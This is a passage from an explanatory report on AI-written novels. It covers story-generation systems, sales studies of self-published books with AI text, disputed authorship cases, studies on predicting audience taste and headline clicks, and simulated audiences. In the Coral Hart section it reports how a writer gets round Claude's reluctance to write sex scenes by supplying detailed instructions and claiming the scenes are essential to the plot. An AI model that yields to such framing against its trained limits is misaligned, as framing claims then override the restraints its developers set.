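The record did worst in a short horror story, where Bishop Armitage in the opening chapter later becomes Bishop Haldane. The judge flagged 15 contradictions in that story, against 6 with the summary. The list of promises also helped less than hoped. In GPT-5.6 Luna's longest stories, the judge found abandoned plot threads almost as often with the list (1.90) as without it (1.94), although DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 1.18 to 0.85. A story can also fulfil a promise in a way that bores the reader.

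### Simulated characters

Other systems try to make the plot follow from what the characters want. *From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Magnet. The user supplies characters and a goal for the story. At each step, a model playing each character proposes what that character does next, and a second model sends back proposals that are vague, implausible or out of character. A third, Claude Opus 4.7, chooses among the proposals and writes the next paragraph. The program then updates a shared record, noting for example that Lucia has revealed the letter she was hiding. When the characters reach the goal, Opus 4.7 sets a new one.

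The characters can't keep a story moving by themselves. Their actions became repetitive after about 15 steps, so Magnet replaces any goal they haven't reached by then. Every 40 steps it also moves the story to a new area of life, such as from a conflict at work to one in the family. The story therefore changes direction on a fixed schedule, whereas Darcy's letter arrives because of what he and Elizabeth have just said to each other.

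Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, marked faults in five stories of each length. In the 100-page stories (50,000 to 60,000 words), they found an average of 86 faults in Magnet's stories and 201 in those by Opus 4.7 alone. Two rival systems, StoryBox and StoryWriter, averaged about 105 each. Both used GPT-5.4 for the prose, while Magnet used Opus 4.7, which may account for some of the difference.

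Magnet's advantage over Opus 4.7 alone also disappears when the judges score a 100-page story as a whole. Magnet scored 80.0 out of 100, Opus 4.7 alone 81.5 and StoryBox 86.2. With only five stories, these gaps could be due to chance, but the scores are no evidence that simulated characters produced a better book.

### Novels without readers

Models did the scoring in both studies. Ho and colleagues checked a sample of the judges' remarks themselves and agreed with 81 to 85 per cent of them, so most of the faults were real. Their check doesn't show what the judges missed, or whether anyone would want to finish the stories. Wan and Chen also checked some of the reported contradictions by hand, but all their scores came from LLM judges.

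A limited search found no blind test in which people read full-length novels by current models. Such a test would be expensive, because 500 people each reading two 100,000-word novels, at nearly seven hours a novel, would need about 6,700 hours in total. So far, the evidence that these methods improve long fiction covers only contradictions and the opinions of LLM judges.

The same expense makes it hard to train a model on whole novels. Wan and Chen instead trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, using LLM judges to reward each chapter for consistency, prose and an accurate record. After 48 rounds of training, it made about a fifth fewer contradictions in 10,000-word stories, though the researchers tested it on only 20 prompts. These rewards come much sooner than a verdict on a finished book, but they can't measure whether chapter thirty makes use of a clue from chapter three.

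## Do novels written with AI sell?

Nobody appears to have run a blind test of whole novels by current models, but many people have bought novels that contain AI text, usually without knowing it. These buyers chose the books themselves, unlike the paid readers in most tests of short fiction. However, sales also depend on the cover, the advertising and the author's earlier books, so they are weaker evidence about the writing than a blind test would be.

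### Sales of 14,419 self-published novels

The most detailed figures come from a study that Chakrabarty, Dhillon and colleagues released in July 2026, before peer review. They studied 14,419 self-published novels in popular genres that came out between January 2023 and March 2026. About 60 per cent were romances. A large publisher supplied daily Amazon sales figures up to the end of June 2026.

The researchers ran the full text of each book through Pangram, the detection program used in the fifty-author comparison. Pangram labels each passage separately. The researchers classed a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram labelled more than 25 per cent of its passages as anything other than human-written, so a book in this class may still be mostly human work.

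Krass reports in *AI-Assisted Writing* that books with substantial AI text made up 20 per cent of the titles but only 12 per cent of the copies sold, counting preorders and each book's first 90 days on sale. They also made up 10 per cent of the best-selling 5 per cent of titles. About 72 of the 2,880 books with substantial AI text, or 2.5 per cent, reached that top group, compared with 5.6 per cent of the other books.

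Novels written with AI had grown to about 20 per cent of quarterly sales by mid-2026 among the novels in the study, which covered only those published in 2023 or later. The most successful one sold 80,431 copies in its first year and earned $643,000 before Amazon took its share.

The researchers also tried other thresholds, and subtracting one result from the next shows how sales varied with the amount of AI text.

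| Share of passages flagged | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Copies per title, relative to the average book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 75.1% | 83.9% | 112% |
| 10% to 25% | 4.9% | 4.0% | 82% |
| 25% to 50% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 85% |
| More than 50% | 15.0% | 7.9% | 53% |

Books with a moderate amount of AI text sold somewhat less than average, and those with mostly AI text sold about half as much. Too much AI text may put readers off, or authors who do more of the writing themselves may be better writers with more followers. These figures probably overstate how well AI books sell, because the researchers left out titles with almost no sales activity, and many AI books hardly sell.

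### Selection by volume

AI novels can take a large share of the bestseller list even if each one is unlikely to succeed. Suppose one human novel in 100 becomes a hit, but only one AI novel in 500. If authors publish 1,000 human novels and 20,000 AI novels, there will be 10 human hits and 40 AI hits. Someone who looked only at the hits would think AI novels were better, even though each one was only a fifth as likely to become a hit.

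Chakrabarty and colleagues think AI books have gained ground mainly by being published in large numbers. Of 385 authors who kept publishing books with substantial AI text after their first, 287 increased their monthly output, and a few produced dozens of books a year. Books with no AI text held about 88 per cent of the top 25 places in genres where AI books were rarest, and about 63 per cent in genres where AI books were most common.

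Revenue per book also fell, even among books with no AI text, so unpopular AI books pulling down the average can't be the only cause. The researchers think that too many books were competing for the same readers. Revenue per book rose in fantasy and horror, the genre group where AI text arrived last and was least common, which makes a general slump in self-publishing a less likely explanation. This is reasonable evidence for crowding, though the genres differ in other ways too.

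Readers spent $1.7 million on just eight books by one author, all with substantial AI text, so volume doesn't explain every success. Those sales would be hard to achieve by releasing books at random. The author probably has a loyal readership, a good sense of what it wants, or both. The study keeps the author anonymous, so nobody outside it can ask which parts the model wrote.

### Phrases from other books

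The researchers also looked for rare phrases that a novel shared with existing books. They counted a phrase as rare if it had at least five words, appeared in no more than five volumes on Google Books and was absent from a huge snapshot of the web. One example is "The question circled his mind like a vulture". They measured how many of a novel's words belonged to such phrases.

Shared phrasing averaged 45.0 per cent in the 50 highest-earning books with substantial AI text, compared with 37.7 per cent in the 50 highest-earning books with no AI text and 19.1 per cent in novels that had won or been nominated for literary awards. AI bestsellers with more shared phrasing tended to earn more. Human bestsellers showed no clear trend, but this difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

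None of this proves that a model copied a particular book. In *What Publishers Must Ask Themselves Now*, a criticism of the study, the book publicist Schmidt objects that romance writers already use much of the same language. Google Books may also hold few self-published romances, so a phrase that looks rare there could still be common in the genre. The human bestsellers are much closer to the AI bestsellers than to the prize novels. Readers of popular fiction seem happy with familiar phrasing whoever writes it, and a model trained on a vast amount of text can supply plenty of it.

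### The same author with and without AI

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, cover a wider market. They took a random sample of 48,193 Amazon e-books, fiction and non-fiction, and ran a 1,000-word preview of each through Pangram. They counted a book as an AI book if Pangram detected any AI text in the preview, so this method misses books whose AI text appears only later.

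AI books had an average of 5.9 ratings, compared with 81.9 for human-written books. Their average score was 4.22 stars, compared with 4.46. The number of ratings matters more because it closely tracks sales, but many of the human-written books came out before 2023 and had longer to collect ratings. After adjusting for the books' age and comparing books in the same category, Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI books attracted 61 per cent fewer ratings.

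Most of that gap comes from differences between the authors who use AI and those who don't. In a second sample, drawn from eight narrower categories, Pangram detected AI in more than 40 per cent of books by authors who had started publishing after 2022, but in only about 10 per cent of books by established authors. In that sample, AI books from 2023 had 89 per cent fewer ratings than other books. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap shrank to 35 per cent.

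The same-author comparison is the best available evidence of what the model contributes, since the author's talent and following are roughly the same for both books. It suggests that using AI made a book less popular, although authors may use AI mainly for books they care less about. The gap in popularity narrowed between 2023 and 2025. Authors' growing experience with AI didn't explain the change, so Reimers and Waldfogel attribute it to better models.

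They also found that the increase in new books did not make the most popular ones more popular. In categories where releases grew fastest, the top 200 new titles each month attracted no more readers than before, while titles further down the ranking attracted more. This is compatible with AI novels taking top places on Amazon, because a book can push another out of the top 25 without being more popular than earlier top 25 books were. A later revision of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, replaces "quality" in the title with "usage", which better describes what the number of ratings measures.

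### What Coral Hart had to add

The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots that finish a book* reports that the writer Coral Hart used models such as Anthropic's Claude to produce more than 200 romances in a year, under 21 pen names, and earned a six-figure income. One of her programs wrote a whole novel in about 45 minutes while she talked to a *New York Times* reporter. Krass puts her total sales at about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per book.

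Hart found that Claude wrote the most elegant prose but was terrible at sexy banter. Other programs wrote explicit scenes that felt rushed and mechanical, with hammering hearts and lovers who always ended up "tangled in the sheets". The models were worst at the slow build-up of sexual tension that romance readers want, and usually went straight to the climax when she asked for a love scene.

Hart gets round Claude's reluctance by giving it very specific instructions, a list of kinks and an assurance that the sex is crucial to the plot. Since instructions are enough, Claude could already write such scenes, but its training had made it hold back. When Hart corrects the pacing, however, she supplies her own knowledge of how long a reader enjoys waiting for a first kiss, which is similar to the editor's knowledge of how long strangers will keep reading. Her sales therefore reflect her judgement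 as well as the model's.

### The dispute over *Shy Girl*

Nobody has established what a model contributed to *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard. Ballard self-published it in February 2025, and Hachette later bought the rights. ΤΟ ΒΗΜΑ's *AI και λογοτεχνία* (2026) reports about 4,900 ratings on Goodreads, averaging 3.52 out of five, and about 1,800 printed copies sold in Britain. In March 2026 Hachette cancelled the American edition after readers accused Ballard of using AI. According to Schmidt, the AI detector Pangram classified 78 per cent of the book as AI-written.

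Ballard denies using AI herself, but says an acquaintance she hired to work on an earlier version used AI tools. Wall writes in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* that there is still no consensus about how the book came about, and that Hachette's decision may reflect doubt rather than proof. Even if Pangram's figure is right, it doesn't show who invented the heroine's captivity or decided how the story should end.

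### What sales prove about ability

The sales figures show that a novel can contain a large amount of AI text and still find tens of thousands of buyers. That supports the short-fiction tests, in which general readers had few objections to AI prose. It also makes it unlikely that readers reject AI prose at book length, though people who bought the novels may not have finished or enjoyed them. Some of the recorded sales may not be purchases, because the Amazon figures don't separate purchases from reading through Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that lets people try a novel at no extra cost.

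Ratings don't fully solve this problem. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) studied reviews of Amazon bestsellers, mostly non-fiction. The book that reviewers most often suspected of being AI-written still averaged 4.1 stars, even though half of its critical reviews included complaints about AI.

None of the 14,419 novels disclosed whether it contained AI text. Buyers therefore weren't reacting to an AI label, which makes the sales more useful for judging the prose but a poor guide to how openly AI-written novels would sell. Elizabeth Ann West, whose company sells only AI-generated novels and labels them as such, told the *New York Times*, "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine".

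The study may also have misjudged which novels contain AI text. Pangram misses most text from fine-tuned models, so some bestsellers that appear to have no AI text may contain a lot of it. If the most skilful producers fine-tune their models, the study understates how well AI novels sell. On the other hand, it may count a human draft as AI text if a model has polished it.

The biggest seller is especially weak evidence because it was the best of 2,880 books. The top seller in any group that size will do far better than a typical book, partly because chance plays a large part in which books become hits. The success rate is more informative. Books with substantial AI text reached the top 5 per cent less than half as often as other books, even though people chose the premises, edited the text and advertised the result.

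### What would count as a popular novel by a model

Showing that a model had written a popular novel unaided would require a complete record of how the book was made. People would give the model only a general instruction, such as "write a romance that many people will want to read". The model would choose the premise, plan and revise the book, and decide when it was finished. A publisher could still provide a cover and advertising, as long as it did the same for comparable novels by people. The book would appear under a new pen name, so that an established author's readers wouldn't buy it for the name.

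The publisher would also have to announce in advance how many novels it would release, and report the sales of all of them. If the model wrote fifty drafts and picked one to publish, that choice would count as part of its ability, because the model would have predicted what readers would like. If the publisher released all fifty and pointed to the one that sold, readers would have made the choice instead.

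Suppose a novel counts as "popular" if it reaches the top 5 per cent of new novels in its genre. About five out of 100 novels that are as good as the rest of the market should reach that level. One success in 100 would therefore be a poor result, and 15 would be very hard to explain by luck.

No documented case meets this standard.

| Case | Sales | Who did the writing |
|---|---|---|
| Best-selling AI novel in the Amazon study | 80,431 copies in a year | An anonymous author; Pangram flagged more than 25% of passages |
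| Coral Hart's romances | About 250 copies each, on average | Models wrote the text under Hart's instructions |
| *Shy Girl* | About 1,800 printed copies in Britain | Disputed |
| *Daggermouth* | More than 31,000 copies in its first week in bookshops | The author denies using AI |
| Bill Johns's 445 books | None at all for some titles | ChatGPT |

The books in which a model's role is clearest sell few copies each. Krass reports that ChatGPT wrote all of Bill Johns's books and that Johns tries to publish ten a week, the most Amazon allows. No public record shows who or what wrote the books that sold well.

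H.M. Wolfe's dystopian romance *Daggermouth* would be the most striking case if a model had written it. Wolfe first published it herself, and the Simon & Schuster edition entered the *New York Times* hardcover fiction list at number one. Pangram rated the book 60 per cent AI. Wolfe denies the allegation, and her publisher stands by her, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Has Plunged the Book Publishing Industry Into Utter Chaos*.

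*AI book witch hunt* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Mohit Iyyer calling such a score "almost statistically impossible" for an entirely human book. That would be true if Pangram's errors were random, because hundreds of false positives would rarely fall in one novel. But if Pangram misclassified one feature of an author's style as AI, it could repeat the error on every page. The *Atlantic* article that made the allegation widely known also acknowledged that there was no definitive proof.

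Even if everyone agreed on how much of a novel's text AI generated, that figure would not show who made the important decisions. In *The Future of Writing Is a Lot Like Hip-Hop* (The Atlantic, 2023), Stephen Marche writes that a computer had to generate 95 per cent of the text of *Death of an Author*. But Marche was in charge, and he had been writing stories with AI since 2017.

Generating the novels for a proper test would be fairly cheap. Wan and Chen paid $1.32 for a 100,000-word story, and at that rate 100 novels would cost about $130. Covers and advertising would cost far more, and the publisher would have to pay for them for all 100 books, including those its editors disliked.

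## Can models predict what an audience will like?

Predicting what an audience will like is a judgement task, and a model might do it well without being able to write a novel. A publisher that could predict which of its 100 manuscripts would sell could avoid paying for covers and advertising for the others. To judge models fairly, we first need to know how well anyone could predict hits, because missing one that nobody could have foreseen doesn't show that a model lacks knowledge.

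### The same songs in eight worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a way to study whether a song's success was luck, even though nobody can release the same song twice. The researchers opened an online music market to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by bands they didn't know. Visitors could play a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it.

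Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned each of the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads.

A song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts. Large random groups have much the same taste, so the same songs should have won in every world if success depended only on the songs and on what teenagers like. The gap between popular and unpopular songs was also wider in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts. A second experiment made the counts harder to ignore by listing the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid. Success became more unequal and less predictable.

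Salganik and colleagues measured a song's appeal by its share of downloads among people who saw no download counts. The most appealing songs still rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result could happen. Market share was hardest to predict for the most appealing songs.

A forecaster could therefore play a song to many people separately, learn how much they like it on average, and still not know whether it would be a hit, because that also depends on what the first few listeners happen to choose. In a later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers reversed the apparent popularity of songs in a market with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs looked popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though the reversal did not last across the market as a whole.

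Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it. But a publisher knows things, such as how well an author's last book sold, that would not have helped predict the success of the study's 48 unknown bands.

They also say that experts routinely fail to predict which songs, books and films will succeed, even with plenty of market research. They suspect the reason is that the market doesn't add up people's separate tastes, not that experts are bad judges of what people like. But no experts took part in the experiment, so it can't show how close a good talent scout comes to the limit.

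### How much is luck?

*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) quantifies this limit. It distinguishes forecasts that fail because the forecaster has too little data or a poor model from those that fail because the outcome is inherently unpredictable. Better models can improve only the first kind.

The limit on prediction depends on how much success varies among works that are equally good in every respect a forecaster could know about. Dividing that variance by the variance in success among all works gives F, which is close to 0 where skill decides almost everything and close to 1 where luck does. A model's R², the share of the variation in success that it explains, can be at most 1 − F.

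Suppose that half of all novels are good and sell 3,000 copies on average, while the other half are weak and sell 1,000. Within each half, sales have a standard deviation of 2,000 copies, or a variance of 4 million. The difference between the halves adds another 1 million, since each half's average is 1,000 copies from the overall average. The total variance is 5 million, so F is 4 million divided by 5 million, or 0.8. An editor who correctly sorted every manuscript into good or weak would explain only 20 per cent of the variation in sales.

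Nobody knows F for real novels, because nobody can list everything a perfect forecaster would know. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts argue that researchers need to work out such limits so that people know what to expect from predictions.

In *Success and luck in creative careers*, Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019) separated luck from individual ability in careers in film, music, books and science. Luck mattered in all four fields, and knowing whom people had worked with did little to help predict when their greatest success would come. According to *Is it getting harder to make a hit?* (2024), these results show that luck matters more in electronic music than in classical music.

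However, Janosov and colleagues infer ability from popularity, so someone whose books always sell counts as able. *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020) disputes this inference because the correlation between popularity and quality ratings in their data is only 0.022 for books and 0.15 for films. Squaring these figures shows that ratings account for about 0.05 per cent of the variation in popularity for books and 2 per cent for films. Ratings are an imperfect measure of quality, because people mostly rate books they expected to like. Even so, a forecaster may predict sales better from the author's reputation than from reading the manuscript.

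### Which headline did readers click?

Headlines are an easier case than songs or novels, because a site can test them on random groups of readers within hours. The clicks show what readers actually choose, and predicting them is much closer to predicting an average response than to predicting a hit.

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used records from Upworthy, a viral news site that tested several headlines for each article between January 2013 and April 2015. They compared only headlines shown with the same picture and opening paragraph, so any real difference in clicks came from the wording. They trained their models on tests from before October 2014, then had them predict the winner in 2,892 pairs of headlines from later tests.

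Jung and An mainly tested Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. When they asked it which headline it would click on, it picked the winner 53.7 per cent of the time. After they fine-tuned it on Upworthy's click records, it picked the winner 86.5 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model from Anthropic, scored 72.1 per cent without fine-tuning.

| Method | Correct |
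|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, asked | 53.7% |
| Simple classifier trained on the words used | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier trained on numerical summaries of meaning | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on clicks | 86.5% |

Even the fine-tuned model with 0.6 billion weights beat Opus 5.5 by 11 points. Better prompting helped but did not close the gap. When Jung and An had Opus reason at length and took the majority of five answers, it reached 73.7 per cent on a sample of 600 pairs, only level with the better of the simple classifiers. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, rose from 62.8 to 71.2 per cent when each question included the ten most similar training pairs and their winners.

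One pair shows the kind of mistake the prompted models made. The article was about Batman's mental health, and two of its headlines were:

- "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree."
- "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?"

Qwen3-8B and Opus 5.5 both chose the second headline, but 120 of every 10,000 readers who saw the first clicked on it, compared with 27 for the second. The fine-tuned model chose the first. The second headline is arguably better written, since it names its subject and makes its point. But it tells readers most of what they would learn by clicking, whereas the first leaves them wondering which superhero it is about. This explanation is a guess, because the records don't include readers' reasons for clicking. Jung and An selected this pair using a rule that both prompted models had to be wrong and only the losing headline could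 contain a question mark, so it illustrates the error but doesn't show how common it is.

### Why prompted models echo stated preferences

The question mark in the Batman headline is part of a pattern in which headlines with question marks tend to lose. Jung and An found a correlation of −0.174 between question marks and winning. Qwen3-8B instead favoured headlines with question marks (+0.075), while Opus 5.5 disfavoured them, but less strongly than readers did (−0.072). After fine-tuning on clicks, Qwen3-8B's correlation was −0.165, almost the same as the readers'.

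Jung and An describe the prompted answers as stated preferences, because they resemble what people say they like more than what people do. This is probably because a model's training text contains plenty of opinions about headlines, including advice on writing them and complaints about clickbait, but very few records of how many people clicked. When a prompt asks which headline the model would click on, the most likely continuation is what a person would answer. That answer can differ from what the person would do, since people who dislike clickbait may still click on it.

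Jung and An's comparison of two questions gives some support to this account. They asked three models for a stated preference (which headline the model would click on) and for a forecast (which headline had received the higher click rate).

| Model | "Which would you click?" | "Which got more clicks?" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B (instruction-tuned) | 51.8% | 56.5% |

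All three models did better when they had to forecast, so they had some idea that what readers click on differs from what they would admit to choosing. But they underestimated how much a question mark hurts, whichever question they answered. Training to be a polite assistant can't fully explain this either, because the version of Qwen3-8B that favoured question marks never had that training.

However, Jung and An did not survey any people. Readers might correctly say that they avoid headlines with question marks, in which case the models would mispredict stated preferences too. To find out, researchers would have to show the same pairs of headlines to a sample of readers and compare their answers with the clicks. The test would still be imperfect, because researchers could not recreate the Upworthy audience of 2014.

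### What did the clicks teach the model?

Fine-tuning could have helped by bringing out knowledge already in Qwen3-8B or by adding new knowledge. To help separate the two, Jung and An left the model's weights unchanged and trained a simple classifier to predict the winner from the model's internal activity while it processed the headlines. This classifier was right 81.3 per cent of the time, compared with 56.1 per cent for a similar classifier given only the model's answers. The model's internal activity therefore already captured most of the differences between headlines that matter, although its answers reflected little of this.

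But the classifier that read the internal activity was also trained on clicks. A model can detect that one headline hides the superhero's name without being able to predict whether that attracts readers or annoys them. The fine-tuned model also improved with more training data, scoring 77.8 per cent with a quarter of the training tests (about 1,900) and 84.5 per cent with half. If fine-tuning had only brought out an ability the model already had, a few examples should have been enough.

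The model learned something fairly general. Jung and An removed every headline pair containing a question mark from the training data of a similar fine-tuned model, then tested it on headlines with question marks. Its score did not measurably change, so it had not just memorised that such headlines lose.

Of the four explanations for a poor result, missing knowledge fits best here, although the gap was small. The model could read headlines well but lacked information about how this audience responded to them. An editor in her first week at Upworthy would have been in much the same position.

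### Easy pairs and old clicks

The 86.5 per cent figure makes the task look more predictable than it is. Jung and An used only the two headlines from each test whose click rates differed most clearly, and they left out tests in which no two headlines differed by more than chance would explain. This excluded about a third of the later tests. An editor has to choose from all the available headlines, including those that would do about equally well.

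When the fine-tuned models had to pick the best of all the headlines in a test, usually about four, they succeeded 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Some of their misses were unavoidable, because when headlines are equally good, chance decides which one wins and no forecaster could pick it reliably.

The study also gives no human score for these pairs, so we don't know whether Opus 5.5's 72.1 per cent is better or worse than an experienced editor would do. Upworthy's editors presumably tested several headlines for each article because they couldn't already tell which would win.

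All the clicks come from one English-language publisher and are more than a decade old. The age of the data seemed to matter little within the years they cover. A fine-tuned model that learned only from tests before late June 2013 lost about four points on headlines from 2015, and a comparison with the simple classifier indicates that much of a loss like this comes from having fewer examples. But this result covers only about two years, and taste in headlines may have changed since then.

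Both authors work for Sigmine, a company that may have an interest in showing that fine-tuning works. But they chose their main comparison before running it, and reported that it failed. It tested whether their new training method would beat an existing one, and the scores of 87.4 and 86.5 per cent were too close to count as a success. Opus 5.5 may also have seen the public Upworthy records during training, but that could only have raised its score.

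### News, likes and watch time

Jung and An repeated the comparison with three other kinds of behaviour. In the first, a model was given up to five articles that Microsoft News had shown to one user in 2019 and had to pick the one the user clicked. In the second, it had to tell whether a short video on a Chinese platform was in the top or bottom quarter for likes per view. In the third, it was given the captions of two videos and had to pick the one that a particular user had watched for more than 18 seconds or to the end. Sonnet 5.5 was the prompted model in all three.

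| Prediction | Guessing | Sonnet 5.5, asked | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes, from the title and category | 50% | 60.6% | 71.8% |
| Likes, with a description of four frames | 50% | 61.7% | 79.1% |
| News clicks | 22% | 28.7% | 31.0% |
| News clicks, with the reader's past clicks | 22% | 38.1% | 40.2% |
| Watch time | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| Watch time, with the viewer's history | 50% | 59.4% | 56.1% |

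Fine-tuning clearly helped only with likes. On 200 new videos with frame descriptions, the fine-tuned model scored 78 per cent and Sonnet scored 58. But a formula using only the video's length scored 68.6 per cent on the first set, so when the fine-tuned model is given only titles, much of its lead may come from estimating the video's length. Jung and An also cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o, given ten examples, picked the more popular of two tweets by the same brand 60 to 62 per cent of the time. A smaller model trained on likes scored 76 to 81 per cent.

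For news, knowing the reader mattered more than training. A forecast about readers in general is of little use for predicting what one of them will do next. Giving the models the last ten headlines the user had clicked on raised both their scores by about nine points. On 3,000 further cases, the two models scored almost the same, with Sonnet at 38.6 per cent and the fine-tuned model at 38.1.

Neither model predicted watch time much better than chance, because a caption gives little indication of whether a video will hold someone's attention. Adding the viewer's history helped Sonnet but not Jung and An's fine-tuned model, and they think this is because its training never taught it to use the history. Likes, news clicks and viewing also depend on what a platform's software showed people, and only the watch-time pairs came from videos that the platform had inserted at random.

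### Simulated audiences

A company can have a model play an audience by answering as many different people would, instead of asking it for one prediction. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how well this works. It combined 20 sets of answers from participants in more than 130 countries, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and ratings of jokes. 45 models then estimated what share of a group would choose each answer.

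A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means the model did no better than giving every answer an equal share. Suppose 80 per cent of people answer yes and 20 per cent no. Equal shares of 50 per cent would be 30 points off. A model that estimates 62 per cent yes is 18 points off, which is 40 per cent less error, so it scores 40. A model that estimates 98 per cent yes is also 18 points off and gets the same score.

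The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero. Larger models did better. Extra reasoning didn't help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly to 39.5 when it reasoned first. Across eight models, scores correlated strongly with general knowledge (0.94 with MMLU-Pro) and much less with advanced mathematics (0.48).

The models did best on opinions and attitudes and worse on choices, such as which of two gambles to take. Hu and colleagues see this as a gap between the values models express and the actions they predict, but people in these datasets mostly said what they would do in an imagined situation, so the comparison is between two kinds of stated preference. Only records such as Upworthy's show what people do when they don't think they are being questioned.

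When predicting how people would rate jokes, even the best models often did worse than a guess that gives each rating an equal share. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the training that makes models avoid offence. Another possible cause is that people disagree so much about jokes that the equal-share guess is hard to beat.

Disagreement causes trouble more generally. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after training to follow instructions. This training raised scores by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed, but lowered them where people were divided. On a yes-or-no question, the benefit disappeared at a split of about 76 to 24. In pretraining, a model does badly if it gives a very low probability to something people often write, so it learns to allow for a range of answers. Later training on human approval rewards the one answer that scores best. The comparison is imperfect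 because the researchers read probabilities directly from the models before this training but asked them to state percentages afterward. Still, the result suggests that models will struggle to predict taste in fiction, since the general readers who compared short excerpts agreed little more often than they would by chance.

All these models are from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones seem to have the same problem. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) had several models simulate 4,277 participants in 15 social science experiments. Three frontier models matched the spread of human answers less well than Chiron, a model fine-tuned on human behaviour. In one experiment, every participant that a frontier model simulated in a given condition gave the same answer. The frontier models also misjudged the size of effects more than an ordinary Qwen model did. This may be partly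 because researchers usually divide the difference between two groups by the spread within them, so a model that makes everyone alike will make small effects look large.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared a model's predictions for 22 survey questions, recorded before real people answered, with the actual answers. The model ranked the average answers fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. But its simulated people varied too little, and the distribution of their answers differed from the human one on 20 of the 22 questions. Fine-tuning on earlier surveys made them vary almost as much as real people but didn't improve the ranking of the averages.

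Asking a model to play more characters doesn't necessarily improve its predictions. Jung and An cite a study by Maiorano in which a panel of ten invented readers did worse at ranking Upworthy headlines than a single prompt about a generic reader. They also cite one by Liang Chen in which simulated customers expressed only half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy. A company that tested a product on such simulated customers would underestimate resistance to it.

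### From average response to a hit

A simulation that makes people too alike is especially misleading about hits, because a book that only one reader in twenty loves can become a hit if those readers urge their friends to read it. Its success then depends a lot on who those friends are and what they have already heard about, as in the music market.

Tests confirm that models struggle to predict what will be popular on social media. In *Forecasting the Buzz*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 7,532 hashtags that trended on the Chinese platform Weibo in late 2024 and had models predict how many views each would get. Prompted models could barely predict which hashtags would get more views. GPT-4o's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with the real order, while conventional statistical models trained on earlier hashtags reached about 0.3.

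The language models were more useful for informing the statistical programs' predictions than for making their own. Xu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini write a short explanation of each hashtag's topic, likely audience and timing, and fed these explanations to the programs, which raised the correlation to 0.39. The explanations evidently contained some relevant information about audiences that the model could not turn into a good numerical prediction itself. Even then, predictions were typically off by a factor of nearly three. Every hashtag in the set had already trended, so the test covered only which hits would be bigger, and the language models are old. *HotComment* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points to another difficulty, that the same online comment can succeed on one platform and fail on another because different people see it.

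Models may also confuse popularity with how often people write about something. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested this with two OLMo models, whose training text is public. They counted how often the names of 2,000 people, places, organisations, products and works of art occurred in that text. They then repeatedly asked each model which of two names was more popular, and ranked the names from its answers. The larger model's ranking correlated at 0.80 with the counts.

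That figure partly reflects the choice of names, half of which were very common in the text and half very rare. The correlation was 0.51 among the common names alone and 0.31 among the rare ones. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models follow the text more closely than they follow real popularity, measured by visits to Wikipedia pages. But their table compares the models' rankings only with the counts, so it doesn't show which the models follow more closely.

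A model that judges popularity in this way would have no basis for judging a first novel by an unknown author. It might also overrate notorious flops, since people write a lot about them. It could seem excellent at predicting the success of films that have already come out, because its training text reflects how much attention each one received. A fair test would use films, books or songs that nobody has yet written about, with every forecast recorded before release. It would also need many of them, since each work is released only once and a single surprise hit could be due to luck.

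## How well do models run simulated companies?

The head of a company has to guess what customers will like and act on that guess, while also making decisions about prices, suppliers and rivals. Researchers can't easily test models on this in real companies, because testing a year of trading would take a full year and couldn't be repeated under the same conditions. With a simulated company, they can test many models in the same market from the same starting point.

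### 500 days at a software company

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts a model in charge of NovaMind, an invented company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The model runs it for 500 simulated days and is scored on the cash left at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

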